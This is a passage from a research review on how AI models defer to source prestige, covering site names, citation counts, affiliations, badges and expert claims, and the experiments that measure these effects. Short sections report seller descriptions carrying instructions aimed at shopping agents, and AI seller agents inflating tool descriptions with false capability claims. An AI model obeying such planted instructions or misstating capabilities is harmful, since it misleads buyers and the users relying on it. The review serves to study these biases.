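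Song and colleagues dealt with the first possibility by matching items from different sites only if they met exactly the same user requirements. Another model judged which requirements each item met from the result's title and snippet, without seeing site names or addresses. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Suppose a user wants a red cotton shirt under $30. A Walmart shirt and an eBay shirt match if both are red and cotton but neither snippet shows a price. A red shirt at $25 with no mention of cotton matches neither of them, although it also meets two requirements.

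To control for position, the researchers gave the model a list of ten results ten times, moving every item one place each time, so each item appeared once in every position. They could then compare whether the model picked the Walmart shirt when it was third with whether it picked the eBay shirt when it was third.

A simple average of these comparisons would favor sites that happened to face weak rivals, so the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their games. A site wins a comparison if the AI model picks only its item, and ties if the AI model picks both or neither. Each site gets a rating β, with 0 for the average site. Against the average site, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the ratio e^β : 1 : νe^(β/2), where ν reflects how common ties are. The *preference score* is the probability of a win minus the probability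 of a loss. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, the site wins 32% of comparisons and loses 19%, for a score of about 12 percentage points.

The researchers reported scores for the four most common sites in each domain, giving 144 combinations of site and model. In 110 of them, the model clearly favoured or avoided the site. The median score was 15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models mostly favoured and avoided the same sites, even when they treated similar businesses differently. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

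Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted only the comparisons in which the model picked exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the model picked the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. If the models had no preference between sites, the two figures should have been about the same. For pairs from neutral sites, the figure was 19%.

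The gap between 68% and 2% is too large to dismiss, but the site's name may not explain all of it. For hotels, every model avoided Facebook, among other sites. A booking page is more useful than a Facebook post to someone who wants a room, even if both meet the same listed requirements. The same runs also determined which sites counted as favoured and supplied the 68% figure, so any unmeasured merit in a site's listings could have both helped it count as favoured and raised that figure.

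Two further tests isolated the effect of the source's name. In the first, 11 of the models received the same search results twice, first with site names and addresses hidden and then with them restored. Restoring them raised the average score of favoured sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. Part of the gap between favoured and avoided sites remained with the names hidden, perhaps because the listings differed in ways the requirements didn't capture.

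In the second test, the researchers matched items from a favoured site with items from an avoided one. They removed the site names from the text, leaving a web address as the only sign of each item's source, and then swapped the addresses. They showed each version in both orders. If addresses had no influence, a model would pick the item with the favoured address half the time. For products, GPT-5.6 Luna picked it 63% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 82%. The effects were smaller for hotels and papers, and three of the 12 models showed no statistically clear effect for hotels.

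This relabelling test is the best evidence that the name itself affects the choice. Because it used only items that met the same requirements, it shows that an address can break a tie, but not how often an address alone would make a model choose a worse product. Even breaking ties is valuable to a seller. Walmart and Amazon both carry listings from outside sellers, so a little-known company can put its product under a favoured address without the retailer having tested it.

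### How a source becomes a shortcut

Song and colleagues also showed how training can create a preference of this kind. They used direct preference optimization, a method that gives a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The two responses selected different products, one of which met exactly one more of the user's requirements. Each product carried an invented shop name, such as Kelto or Varnis. Kelto's name appeared on the better product in 80%, 50% or 20% of pairs, depending on the version of the training.

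They then tested three small models on products that met the same requirements. The models picked the target shop about half the time after the 50% training, 70% to 75% of the time after the 80% training, and 25% to 29% of the time after the 20% training. The training rewarded them only for choosing the better product, but they learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut.

Kelto's name was real evidence of quality during the 80% training, since it was four times as likely to be on the better product as on the worse one. A buyer who couldn't see the products should have used it. But the models could see both products, so they were double counting when they added Kelto's reputation to their own assessments.

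The same method can remove a preference. Before training, the three models picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon's name appeared equally often on the better and the worse product, they picked it in 50% to 52%. In the live searches, sites whose items met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 across the three domains for the 20 most common sites. This pattern is consistent with commercial models having acquired their preferences in the same way, but neither it nor the training results prove that they did.

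Models rely more on a source's name when other information is missing. In one example, a user wanted Star Wars children's clothes for under $50, and neither snippet gave a price. The model chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one because of "typical Walmart pricing". Song and colleagues tested five models on pairs like this, and the models picked the product from the favoured shop 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered the figure for every model, by 3 to 28 percentage points. An assistant that reads only a snippet may similarly use an award in place of a test result it hasn't seen.

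### What models state and what they do

Auditors cannot rely on asking an assistant which sources it trusts, because its answers may not match its behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to resolve a conflict.

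The models' stated rankings also agreed with one another more than their behaviour did, so asking them for rankings made them look more alike than they were. Khan and colleagues found that the match between direct and indirect rankings varied widely by model and type of source. They concluded that an audit has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

A model may identify the more reliable source and still not favor its claim. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional cases in which two observers disagreed. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked the models which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the observers' records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

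Eight of the models identified the better record at least 98% of the time, but swapping the observers' records affected their choices very differently. It moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of these responses is correct. But if the observers differ only in their records, the evidence favours the better one by about seven to one, and a model should always choose that observer's claim. Most of the models therefore gave a source's record too little weight, which is the opposite error to being too impressed by a name.

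The gap between knowing and acting helps to explain why instructions have mixed results. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, the preference hardly changed and sometimes grew. Song and colleagues told shopping models that a site's address had "no relation whatsoever" to the price, but this had almost no effect. Instructions that gave the models something specific to act on worked better. When choosing among Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Song and colleagues weakened the preference for a favoured shop by telling models that the other shop was usually cheap, but this requires knowing which shop the model avoids and may mean telling it something false.

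Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a prompt that restated the relevant facts, organised them by source, and added a rule for weighing them. In the two larger models, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 point in one and 5 in the other to about 65 in both. Most of the increase came from the rule, and some came from restating the facts. The smallest model barely responded. A prompt can therefore make some models use a source's record, but someone first has to supply a trustworthy record.

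### What each kind of experiment can show

Invented sources allow the cleanest comparisons. A model can't have learned anything about the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, so its preference must come from the type of institution the name suggests. This also limits the results, because people don't rank sources by type alone. Schuster and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The models they tested also had to answer without reasoning first, and none was a commercial model of the kind used in the leading assistants.

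Experiments with real brands measure the reputations that models have learned, including how these vary by subject, but can't easily separate the parts of a reputation. A model that favours the BBC might be responding to its accuracy, its fame, its politics or the writing style its name suggests. Experiments with live search show that preferences found in the laboratory also appear when unequal results compete, as they ordinarily do. But Song and colleagues' models used a single search service and couldn't open the pages they found. A model that could read the full listing might rely less on the site's name.

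Many of these experiments may also understate the effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) credited the same wrong answer to different sources and found that models adopted it far more often from a credible-looking outside source than from the user. Answers that were presented as the official output of a lookup tool were especially influential. Schuster and colleagues put their records in the user's message, as Song and colleagues did with their search results. Deployed assistants usually receive search results from a tool, which may give the sources more authority.

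Ashkinaze and colleagues built a test of whether the preferences are deserved, which none of the three designs shows. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the test credits altered answers to real news sites that have outside reliability scores, and it distinguishes misjudging a site's reliability from judging it well but failing to use that judgment. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the models distinguished reliable from unreliable sites at close to chance, and relied on a site's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability. If assistants that search behave the same way, someone with a doubtful claim would do better to place it on a popular site with lax standards than on a careful site that few people read.

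## Experiments with journals, citation counts and author rank

An assistant that recommends scholarly papers often sees signs of each paper's standing next to its title and abstract, including the journal or conference that published it, its citation count, and its authors' employers and track records. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the journal or conference name. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested all of these signs together in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*.

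They gathered 1,250 computer science papers on 25 topics and wrote ten research questions for each topic, such as "What are state-of-the-art methods for abstractive text summarization?" For each question, a model saw ten papers and recommended one. Three of the ten were top-tier, three mid-tier and two low-tier, and two were recent. Each entry gave the title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with the authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

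The researchers kept the papers' titles, abstracts and order fixed, and made two altered versions of each list. In the *swapped* version, they exchanged the prestige data of high-ranking and low-ranking papers. For example, they swapped the details of a sentiment analysis paper from NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, which had 767 citations, with those of a paper from a little-known publication, which had 60. In the *inflated* version, they gave mid-tier papers elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations.

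The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models that they class as frontier models. They ran each model under three instructions: a neutral one, a mild one to disregard prestige, and a strong one to do so. The tests produced 17,898 usable answers. Swapping the prestige data changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and inflating it changed 21.7%.

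| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Picks of inflated papers, relative to chance | Swap changes, neutral → mild instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 | 21.2% → 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 | 26.4% → 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 | 27.6% → 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 | 44.8% → 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 | 49.0% → 42.5% |
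| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 | 60.0% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 | 73.6% → 65.2% |

The first two columns of figures average over all three instructions. Under the neutral instruction, which is closest to an ordinary request, a swap changed 44.2% of recommendations. Swap rates also varied widely by topic, from 15.7% for questions about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarization.

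### Which signals carried the most weight

Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot on three of the small models to decide how much weight each signal should have in a paper's overall prestige score. Each list in the pilot contained ten entries with the same title and abstract but different prestige data. A logistic regression on 15,000 observations estimated how much each signal changed the odds that a model would pick an entry. Each weight combined the size of the signal's coefficient with its contribution to the regression's explanatory power. The weights were 0.353 for venue, 0.292 for the authors' median h-index, 0.187 for their highest h-index, 0.137 for citations and 0.031 for affiliation.

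The weights measure only the signals' relative influence. Raising the venue score by one standard deviation raised the odds of a pick by about 24%, which would take a typical entry from roughly a 7% chance to 9%. The regression predicted the choices only slightly better than guessing (its McFadden R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model, was 0.033). This fit is surprisingly poor, given that the entries differed only in their prestige data and their place in the list. A more prestigious affiliation made a pick slightly less likely, but its weight is positive because the calculation ignored the coefficient's sign.

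Venue also outweighed affiliation when Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models score applicants for jobs, loans, grants and scholarships out of 10. Publication in *Nature* rather than a minor open-access journal added 1.94 points, while affiliation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rather than the University of Guayaquil added 0.34. This is weak evidence because publishing in *Nature* is an achievement that ought to help at least some of these applicants, and because Leyva-Vázquez edits the minor journal.

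### How many of the changes were random

Jinadu and colleagues attribute every changed recommendation to the prestige data, because nothing else in the prompt differed. But the models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often a model changed its recommendation when it saw the same list twice. That rate could be high. A model that picks one paper 80% of the time and another 20% will give different answers in 32% of repeated pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). None of the three frontier models changed its recommendation that often after a swap.

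The swap still affected the recommendations. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of them on the original lists, and the same papers received 32.5% after the swap. Random variation would move choices in both directions and leave these shares about the same. So the swap must account for changes in at least 19.6% of the recommendations, which is half of the 39.2% that changed.

The swap removed most of the top-tier papers' advantage without giving low-tier papers one. Low-tier papers, now with impressive credentials, rose from 11.8% of recommendations to 20.2%, almost exactly their share of the list. Top-tier papers still received slightly more than their 30% share, so the text of a paper, or the model's memory of it, must still have influenced the recommendations.

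The researchers' own test of direction is harder to interpret. Only 40.9% of the changes after a swap went to a paper with a higher prestige score than the one the model had dropped. If both scores come from the swapped list, as the paper's wording suggests, this is puzzling, because a model that followed prestige would mostly drop papers that had just lost it, and the replacement would nearly always score higher. If the dropped paper keeps its original score, a low figure is almost inevitable, because so many of the original choices were top-tier. The researchers say that the swap scatters choices across the list. The shift in the tiers' shares is better evidence that models respond to prestige.

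The evidence that inflation affects recommendations is much weaker. Here 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher score, but inflated papers received only 27.1% of all recommendations, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. Chance is an imperfect benchmark because models picked mid-tier papers less often than chance even before the inflation. But the share of mid-tier papers rose only from 20.8% before to 22.8% after.

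Some of these figures also conflict. The paper refers to one inflated entry in each list, but a chance rate of 25.6% implies two or three. The researchers say they inflated mid-tier papers, but the inflated papers' 27.1% is larger than the 22.8% for all mid-tier papers. They may have inflated papers in other tiers too, or the two figures may use different definitions.

In this experiment, losing prestige hurt strong papers far more than gaining it helped average ones, although someone promoting a mediocre paper can inflate its credentials much more easily than remove a rival's. One reason may be that the inflated papers still had to compete with top-tier papers that kept their prestige. In the researchers' example, inflation raised a paper's score from 0.373 to 0.737, but the NAACL paper in the same list scored 0.912. Qwen 2.5 was the main exception, picking inflated papers 1.43 times as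 often as chance.

### The say-do gap

The mild instruction told models not to consider "author fame, institution prestige, h-index, or citation counts". The strong one told them to ignore all signs of prestige, including venues, and to judge only the abstract. Compared with the neutral instruction, the strong one reduced changes in the models' choices after a swap from 44.2% to 31.4%, and mentions of prestige in their explanations from 31.6% to 7.6%. Jinadu and colleagues call this a *say-do gap*, because the models' explanations improved more than their choices did.

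Changes and mentions are measured on different scales, so their relative falls are easier to compare. Changes fell by 29% and mentions by 76%. The 29% probably understates the instruction's effect, because the instruction could not have prevented random changes. If 20 of the 44.2 points were random, the other changes fell from 24.2 points to 11.4, or by 53%, which is still less than the fall in mentions.

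The prompts explain some of the remaining gap between how much prestige influenced the models and how often they mentioned it. Both instructions also covered what the models should write about. The mild one asked for a justification "focusing only on technical merit", so a model that obeyed would stop mentioning prestige even if it had influenced the choice. The researchers also counted mentions by searching for set phrases, including "impactful" and "recent", which need not refer to prestige. Fewer than 3% of the mentions concerned the venue, which was the strongest signal in the pilot. An auditor who reads a model's explanations will therefore miss much of the influence of prestige, but the gap isn't evidence that models hide their reasons.

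The mild instruction reduced mentions by 18.2 points but changes by only 2.3, which was not statistically significant. It made the three frontier models slightly worse, raising their rate of change as a group by 3.9 points (p = 0.02), though no single model's rise was significant. The rises amount to 12 of 250 questions for GPT-5.4, 11 for Gemini and 6 for Claude. These models may have relied more on venues because the mild instruction left them off its list, but the two instructions also differed in emphasis, so the experiment can't confirm this.

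On the inflated lists, even the strong instruction lowered the rate of change only from 21.8% to 21.0%. The researchers conclude that instructions help models resist swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. However, the same result would appear if most of the changes after inflation were random.

### References from memory

Models favour highly cited papers even when they suggest references without searching and without access to citation counts. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) replaced the citations in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers with blanks and asked GPT-4 to fill them. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after controlling for year, venue, title length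 and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, the same group (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 10,000 papers across the sciences and humanities. Fewer than half of the 274,951 references GPT-4o suggested matched a real record. Of those that did, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than double the rate for human authors.

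Models could produce this pattern without any deference to prestige if they recall famous papers better. A famous paper appears many times in training data, so a model can reproduce its title accurately. When a model tries to cite an obscure paper, it is more likely to invent a reference, which drops out of the comparison. The first study supports this explanation, because the human authors had tended to cite less famous work in the places where GPT-4 invented a reference.

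Models that search for papers don't have to recall them, but they may still concentrate their citations on a few. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on lists of 30 real papers with invented authors, random years, and no venues or citation counts. The models could cite at most ten papers from each list. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice, and models from different companies favoured much the same papers. Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them completed much of the task. Repeated citation of the same papers in AI-written reviews therefore doesn't by itself show that the models are responding to prestige.

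### Affiliations in AI peer review

Reviewing is a harder test of prestige's influence than recommending, because the model can judge the paper itself. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They invented 40 authors and placed each at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. Across 402,500 responses, a less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely statistically significant.

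Naming any author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with anonymous papers, a larger effect than the choice of university had. The very large number of responses makes the estimates precise for these ten papers, but ten papers can't represent science in general. *PNAS* had also already accepted all ten, and the researchers point out that an affiliation could matter more for a borderline submission.

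GPT-4o-mini could identify from the text who wrote six of the ten papers, so Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts. Jinadu and colleagues did not reword theirs, so some of their models may have recalled a paper's true standing from training, which would have weakened the effect of false details.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation. Two larger open-weight models reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. One gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to those from highly ranked institutions and 7.38 to those from invented, obscure-sounding ones. The other model's scores were just as close.

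These models hardly responded to quality either. Human reviewers gave clearly weak papers an average of 3.4 and clearly strong ones 6.8, while the models gave both groups scores above 7. The models also caught only 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had inserted. A model that gives nearly every paper the same score will look unbiased. Howell and colleagues cite another audit in which a bias was weaker in the models' final ratings than in the probabilities behind them.

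*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports much larger apparent effects on acceptance. Of the papers that the model QwQ-32B had rejected without an affiliation, 21.4% rose above the acceptance threshold when a strong affiliation was added, and 17.5% did with a weak one. The strength of the affiliation therefore explains only about 4 of the 21.4 points. The rest could come from showing any affiliation, as in the *PNAS* experiment, or from random variation in the ratings. Among papers the model had accepted, 7.9% fell below the threshold with a weak affiliation and 3.2% with a strong one.

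### Prizes

No published experiment appears to test whether a best-paper award or a scientific prize changes how an AI model evaluates the same paper. The closest evidence concerns human reviewers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes a field experiment by Huber and colleagues with a finance manuscript. 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only the name of an unknown author, compared with 23% when they saw only the name of a Nobel laureate. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) adapts the design for AI judges but varies the file name instead of the author's honours.

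The results for citations and affiliations are a poor guide to how a model would treat a prize. A Nobel Prize is evidence about an author's career, whereas a best-paper award is a claim that a committee judged the paper better than others. A model that gives little weight to an author's university might still give a lot to that claim. The claim is also easy to make, because anyone can add "Best Paper Award" to a web page, and some conferences that accept almost any paper for a fee hand out such awards. A citation count, by contrast, can be checked against a public index.

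## Experiments with badges and expert recommendations in shopping

A seller can add "recommended by experts" to a product description for free. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much more the seller could then charge. The researchers used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with the products in each pair matched on price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added one sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts", to one product's description and asked a model which product it would recommend to a customer. The sentence appeared equally often on each product and on the first and second options. The main experiment had 113,472 trials across seven models.

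### The price of a sentence

The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps, up to 26% above its rival's. The *price-equivalent* of a sentence is the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time. Suppose a model chooses it in 60% of trials at a premium of 18%, and in 20% of trials at a premium of 26%. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at a premium of 20%, which is the price-equivalent.

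For GPT-4o, the four-word expert recommendation offset a 19.8% higher price on headphones. A seller of $130 headphones could add it, raise the price to about $156, and still win half of GPT-4o's recommendations against an otherwise identical rival at $130.

The usual measure, how often a model chooses the product with the added sentence when prices are equal, hides these differences. In six of the tests on headphones, GPT-4o chose that product at least 95% of the time, yet the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the six sentences, "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," won 99% of the choices but was worth a premium of only 2.0%. A win rate near 100% therefore doesn't show that a model gives a claim much weight.

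Ranking sentences by win rate can even put them in the wrong order. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but was worth 1.6%. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won 72% against a rival whose description stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", but it was worth 22.3%.

Only the larger popularity claims had much effect on GPT-4o's choices. "A popular choice" had a price-equivalent of 0.7%, and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" had one of 1.3%. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" reached 12.9%, and a "#1 best-selling" version with 100,000 customers reached 21.4%. The wording changed along with the numbers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

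The kind of expert also mattered to GPT-4o's choices. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, while "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. The model therefore responded to more than the word "experts", but a seller can easily get around this by naming the right kind of expert.

Other models gave the same sentences very different weight. The table shows results for headphones. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the first option about 97% of the time regardless of the descriptions. It adds Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

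| Model | Choices won by expert recommendation at equal prices | Price-equivalent of expert recommendation | Price-equivalent of "#1 best-selling" claim | Picks the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.8% | 21.4% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 18% |
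| Nova Micro | 89% | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 1% |
| Jev | 100% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 0% |

The last column matters because a price-equivalent depends on how strongly a model reacts to price as well as to the sentence. Nova Micro kept choosing the "best-selling" product at more than twice its rival's price, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's low figure for the expert recommendation to its strong reaction to price. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o reacted to price just as strongly and its figure was 12 times as high. Claude Sonnet also seems to have given the expert recommendation less weight than GPT-4o did.

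Most of these models were already old when they were tested in mid-2026. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The two Claude models were newer and responded less to the experts, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. The percentages are also rough. GPT-4o's figure for the "10,000 customers" sentence ranged from 10% for one pair of headphones to more than 26% for another, and rewording the question shifted some figures by up to 8 percentage points.

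Whether a 20% premium is too much depends on how often such sentences are true. Suppose half of all headphones at this price are good, and a good pair is worth $60 more to the buyer than a bad one. Paying $26 extra for the recommended pair then makes sense only if the recommendation raises the chance that it is good from 50% to at least 93%. For that, good pairs must be about 14 times as likely as bad ones to be recommended. A reviewer who tests headphones carefully might achieve that ratio. A sentence that names no expert, and that any seller can write, should have a ratio close to 1. The researchers treated all their sentences as true, but the models had no way to check them.

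In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) added an invented award, the "Global Cosmetic Innovation Award", to their product text. The same passage also claimed a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, a journal article and the support of 97% of dermatologists, so the experiment can't isolate the award's effect.

### Badges awarded by the shop

A shop's own badge is different, because sellers can't normally award it to themselves. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop called ACES with eight products on its results page. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly gave some of them an "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" or "Only X Remaining" tag. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1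 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a user who had stated no preferences.

The researchers estimated the effect of each feature with a conditional logit model, in which a feature with coefficient β multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^β. For GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" badge had a coefficient of 0.802, which multiplies the odds by 2.23. The badge would raise a 10% chance of selection to 19.9%.

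| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with "Overall Pick" (10% without) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with "Sponsored" (10% without) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with "Overall Pick", text-only list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Price rise that cancels out "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that cancels out a move to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
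| Price rise that cancels out 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |

The badge had a much larger effect when the models received the products as a text list without images. An assistant that gets product data in this form may therefore be influenced more by badges than one that looks at the page.

The price rises in the table are also price-equivalents, but they aren't comparable with those of Buecheler and colleagues. The products in ACES differed in brand, rating and reviews, so a 10% price rise cut a product's odds with GPT-4.1 by only about 14%, whereas the same rise between two identical products made GPT-4o switch almost every time. The 138% figure for Gemini is an extrapolation, since the random changes seldom raised a price by more than about 80%.

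All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand two. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Sponsorship can still help a product if it buys a better position, even though the tag itself makes the models less likely to choose it.

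The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag matches how a sensible shopper would behave, but it gives sellers a reason to spend money on awards instead of paid placement. An award label may raise a seller's chances of being chosen, and the page need not mention that the seller paid for it.

The badge mattered most when the model had little information about the user. Allouah and colleagues added a line saying the user was price sensitive, along with an instruction to ignore position. In the screenshot version, the effect of "Overall Pick" then disappeared for Claude and GPT-4.1. For Gemini, the badge multiplied the odds by 1.3, down from about 9. On its own, the instruction to ignore position left most of the badge's effect in place. An assistant that asks what the user wants may therefore rely less on badges, even if it isn't warned about them.

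Following a badge may not harm the buyer when the options are close. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find a stainless steel deep frying pan. The model called two pans excellent and chose the one with three-layer construction. When the researchers put "[Amazon's Choice] [Best Seller]" in front of the other pan's name, DeepSeek-R1 switched to that pan and cited the labels. The paper counts the first choice as correct, but the second pan was 5.5 inches high and had "Deep Frying Pan" in its name, so it arguably fitted the request better. The form of the labels is more worrying than the outcome, because they were plain text, and a model that relies on such text may also rely on it when a seller has typed it.

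### Fake credentials in a market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested credentials that businesses had made up. In their simulated market, some AI agents shopped for customers and others represented Mexican restaurants or contractors. A shopping agent searched for businesses, asked them about prices and services, received proposals and paid for one. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as flautas at a restaurant with live music.

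Some business descriptions were honest. Others claimed fake honours, such as "MICHELIN GUIDE FEATURED" and "JAMES BEARD AWARD NOMINATED", or invented popularity, such as "JOIN 50,000+ SATISFIED CUSTOMERS!" Other descriptions spread fear about rivals or contained instructions aimed at the shopping agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also mostly unaffected by the fake honours and popularity claims, although Gemini was vulnerable to the more forceful instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the manipulative businesses. Fake honours and invented customers worked especially well on the two smaller models. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed so few purchases that little can be learned from its results.

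GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had strongly favoured products with an "Overall Pick" badge in ACES. The difference may be because they trust a shop's badge more than a business's praise of itself, which would be sensible. It could also be because the customers in this market had definite requirements, or because the fake honours were in capital letters that looked like advertising. Neither experiment compared the same endorsement from the platform and from the seller, so the first explanation remains untested.

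Some of the apparent resistance may also have come from agents choosing quickly. In a separate test, every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that pays whichever restaurant answers first may never consider the Michelin claim. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other effect they measured.

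### Sellers that inflate their own claims

In these experiments, people decided what the sellers would claim. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents decide and checked the results. They took 20 real data-collection tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 kinds of information it returned, such as a price or a follower count.

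Seller agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round. Their instructions neither encouraged exaggeration nor asked for honesty. Each seller saw its tool's original description and a sample of the tool's real output, so most had good evidence of what their tool could do.

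With all five models that Tang and colleagues used as sellers, the descriptions came to include claims to provide information that the tools failed to return for most products or accounts. On Amazon, the original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 such claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as sellers, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

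The milder exaggeration did buyers little harm. In 11 of the 16 markets with the first four models, buyers answered more questions than with the original descriptions. Many of the added claims were true and helped buyers tell the capable tools apart. But sellers could still lose out. On Amazon, when the sellers were Grok, the most capable tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 47%, mostly because buyers moved to other capable tools.

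The Gemini sellers copied the most successful descriptions until they all sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions, and they chose tools that could answer almost nothing a quarter to two fifths of the time. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

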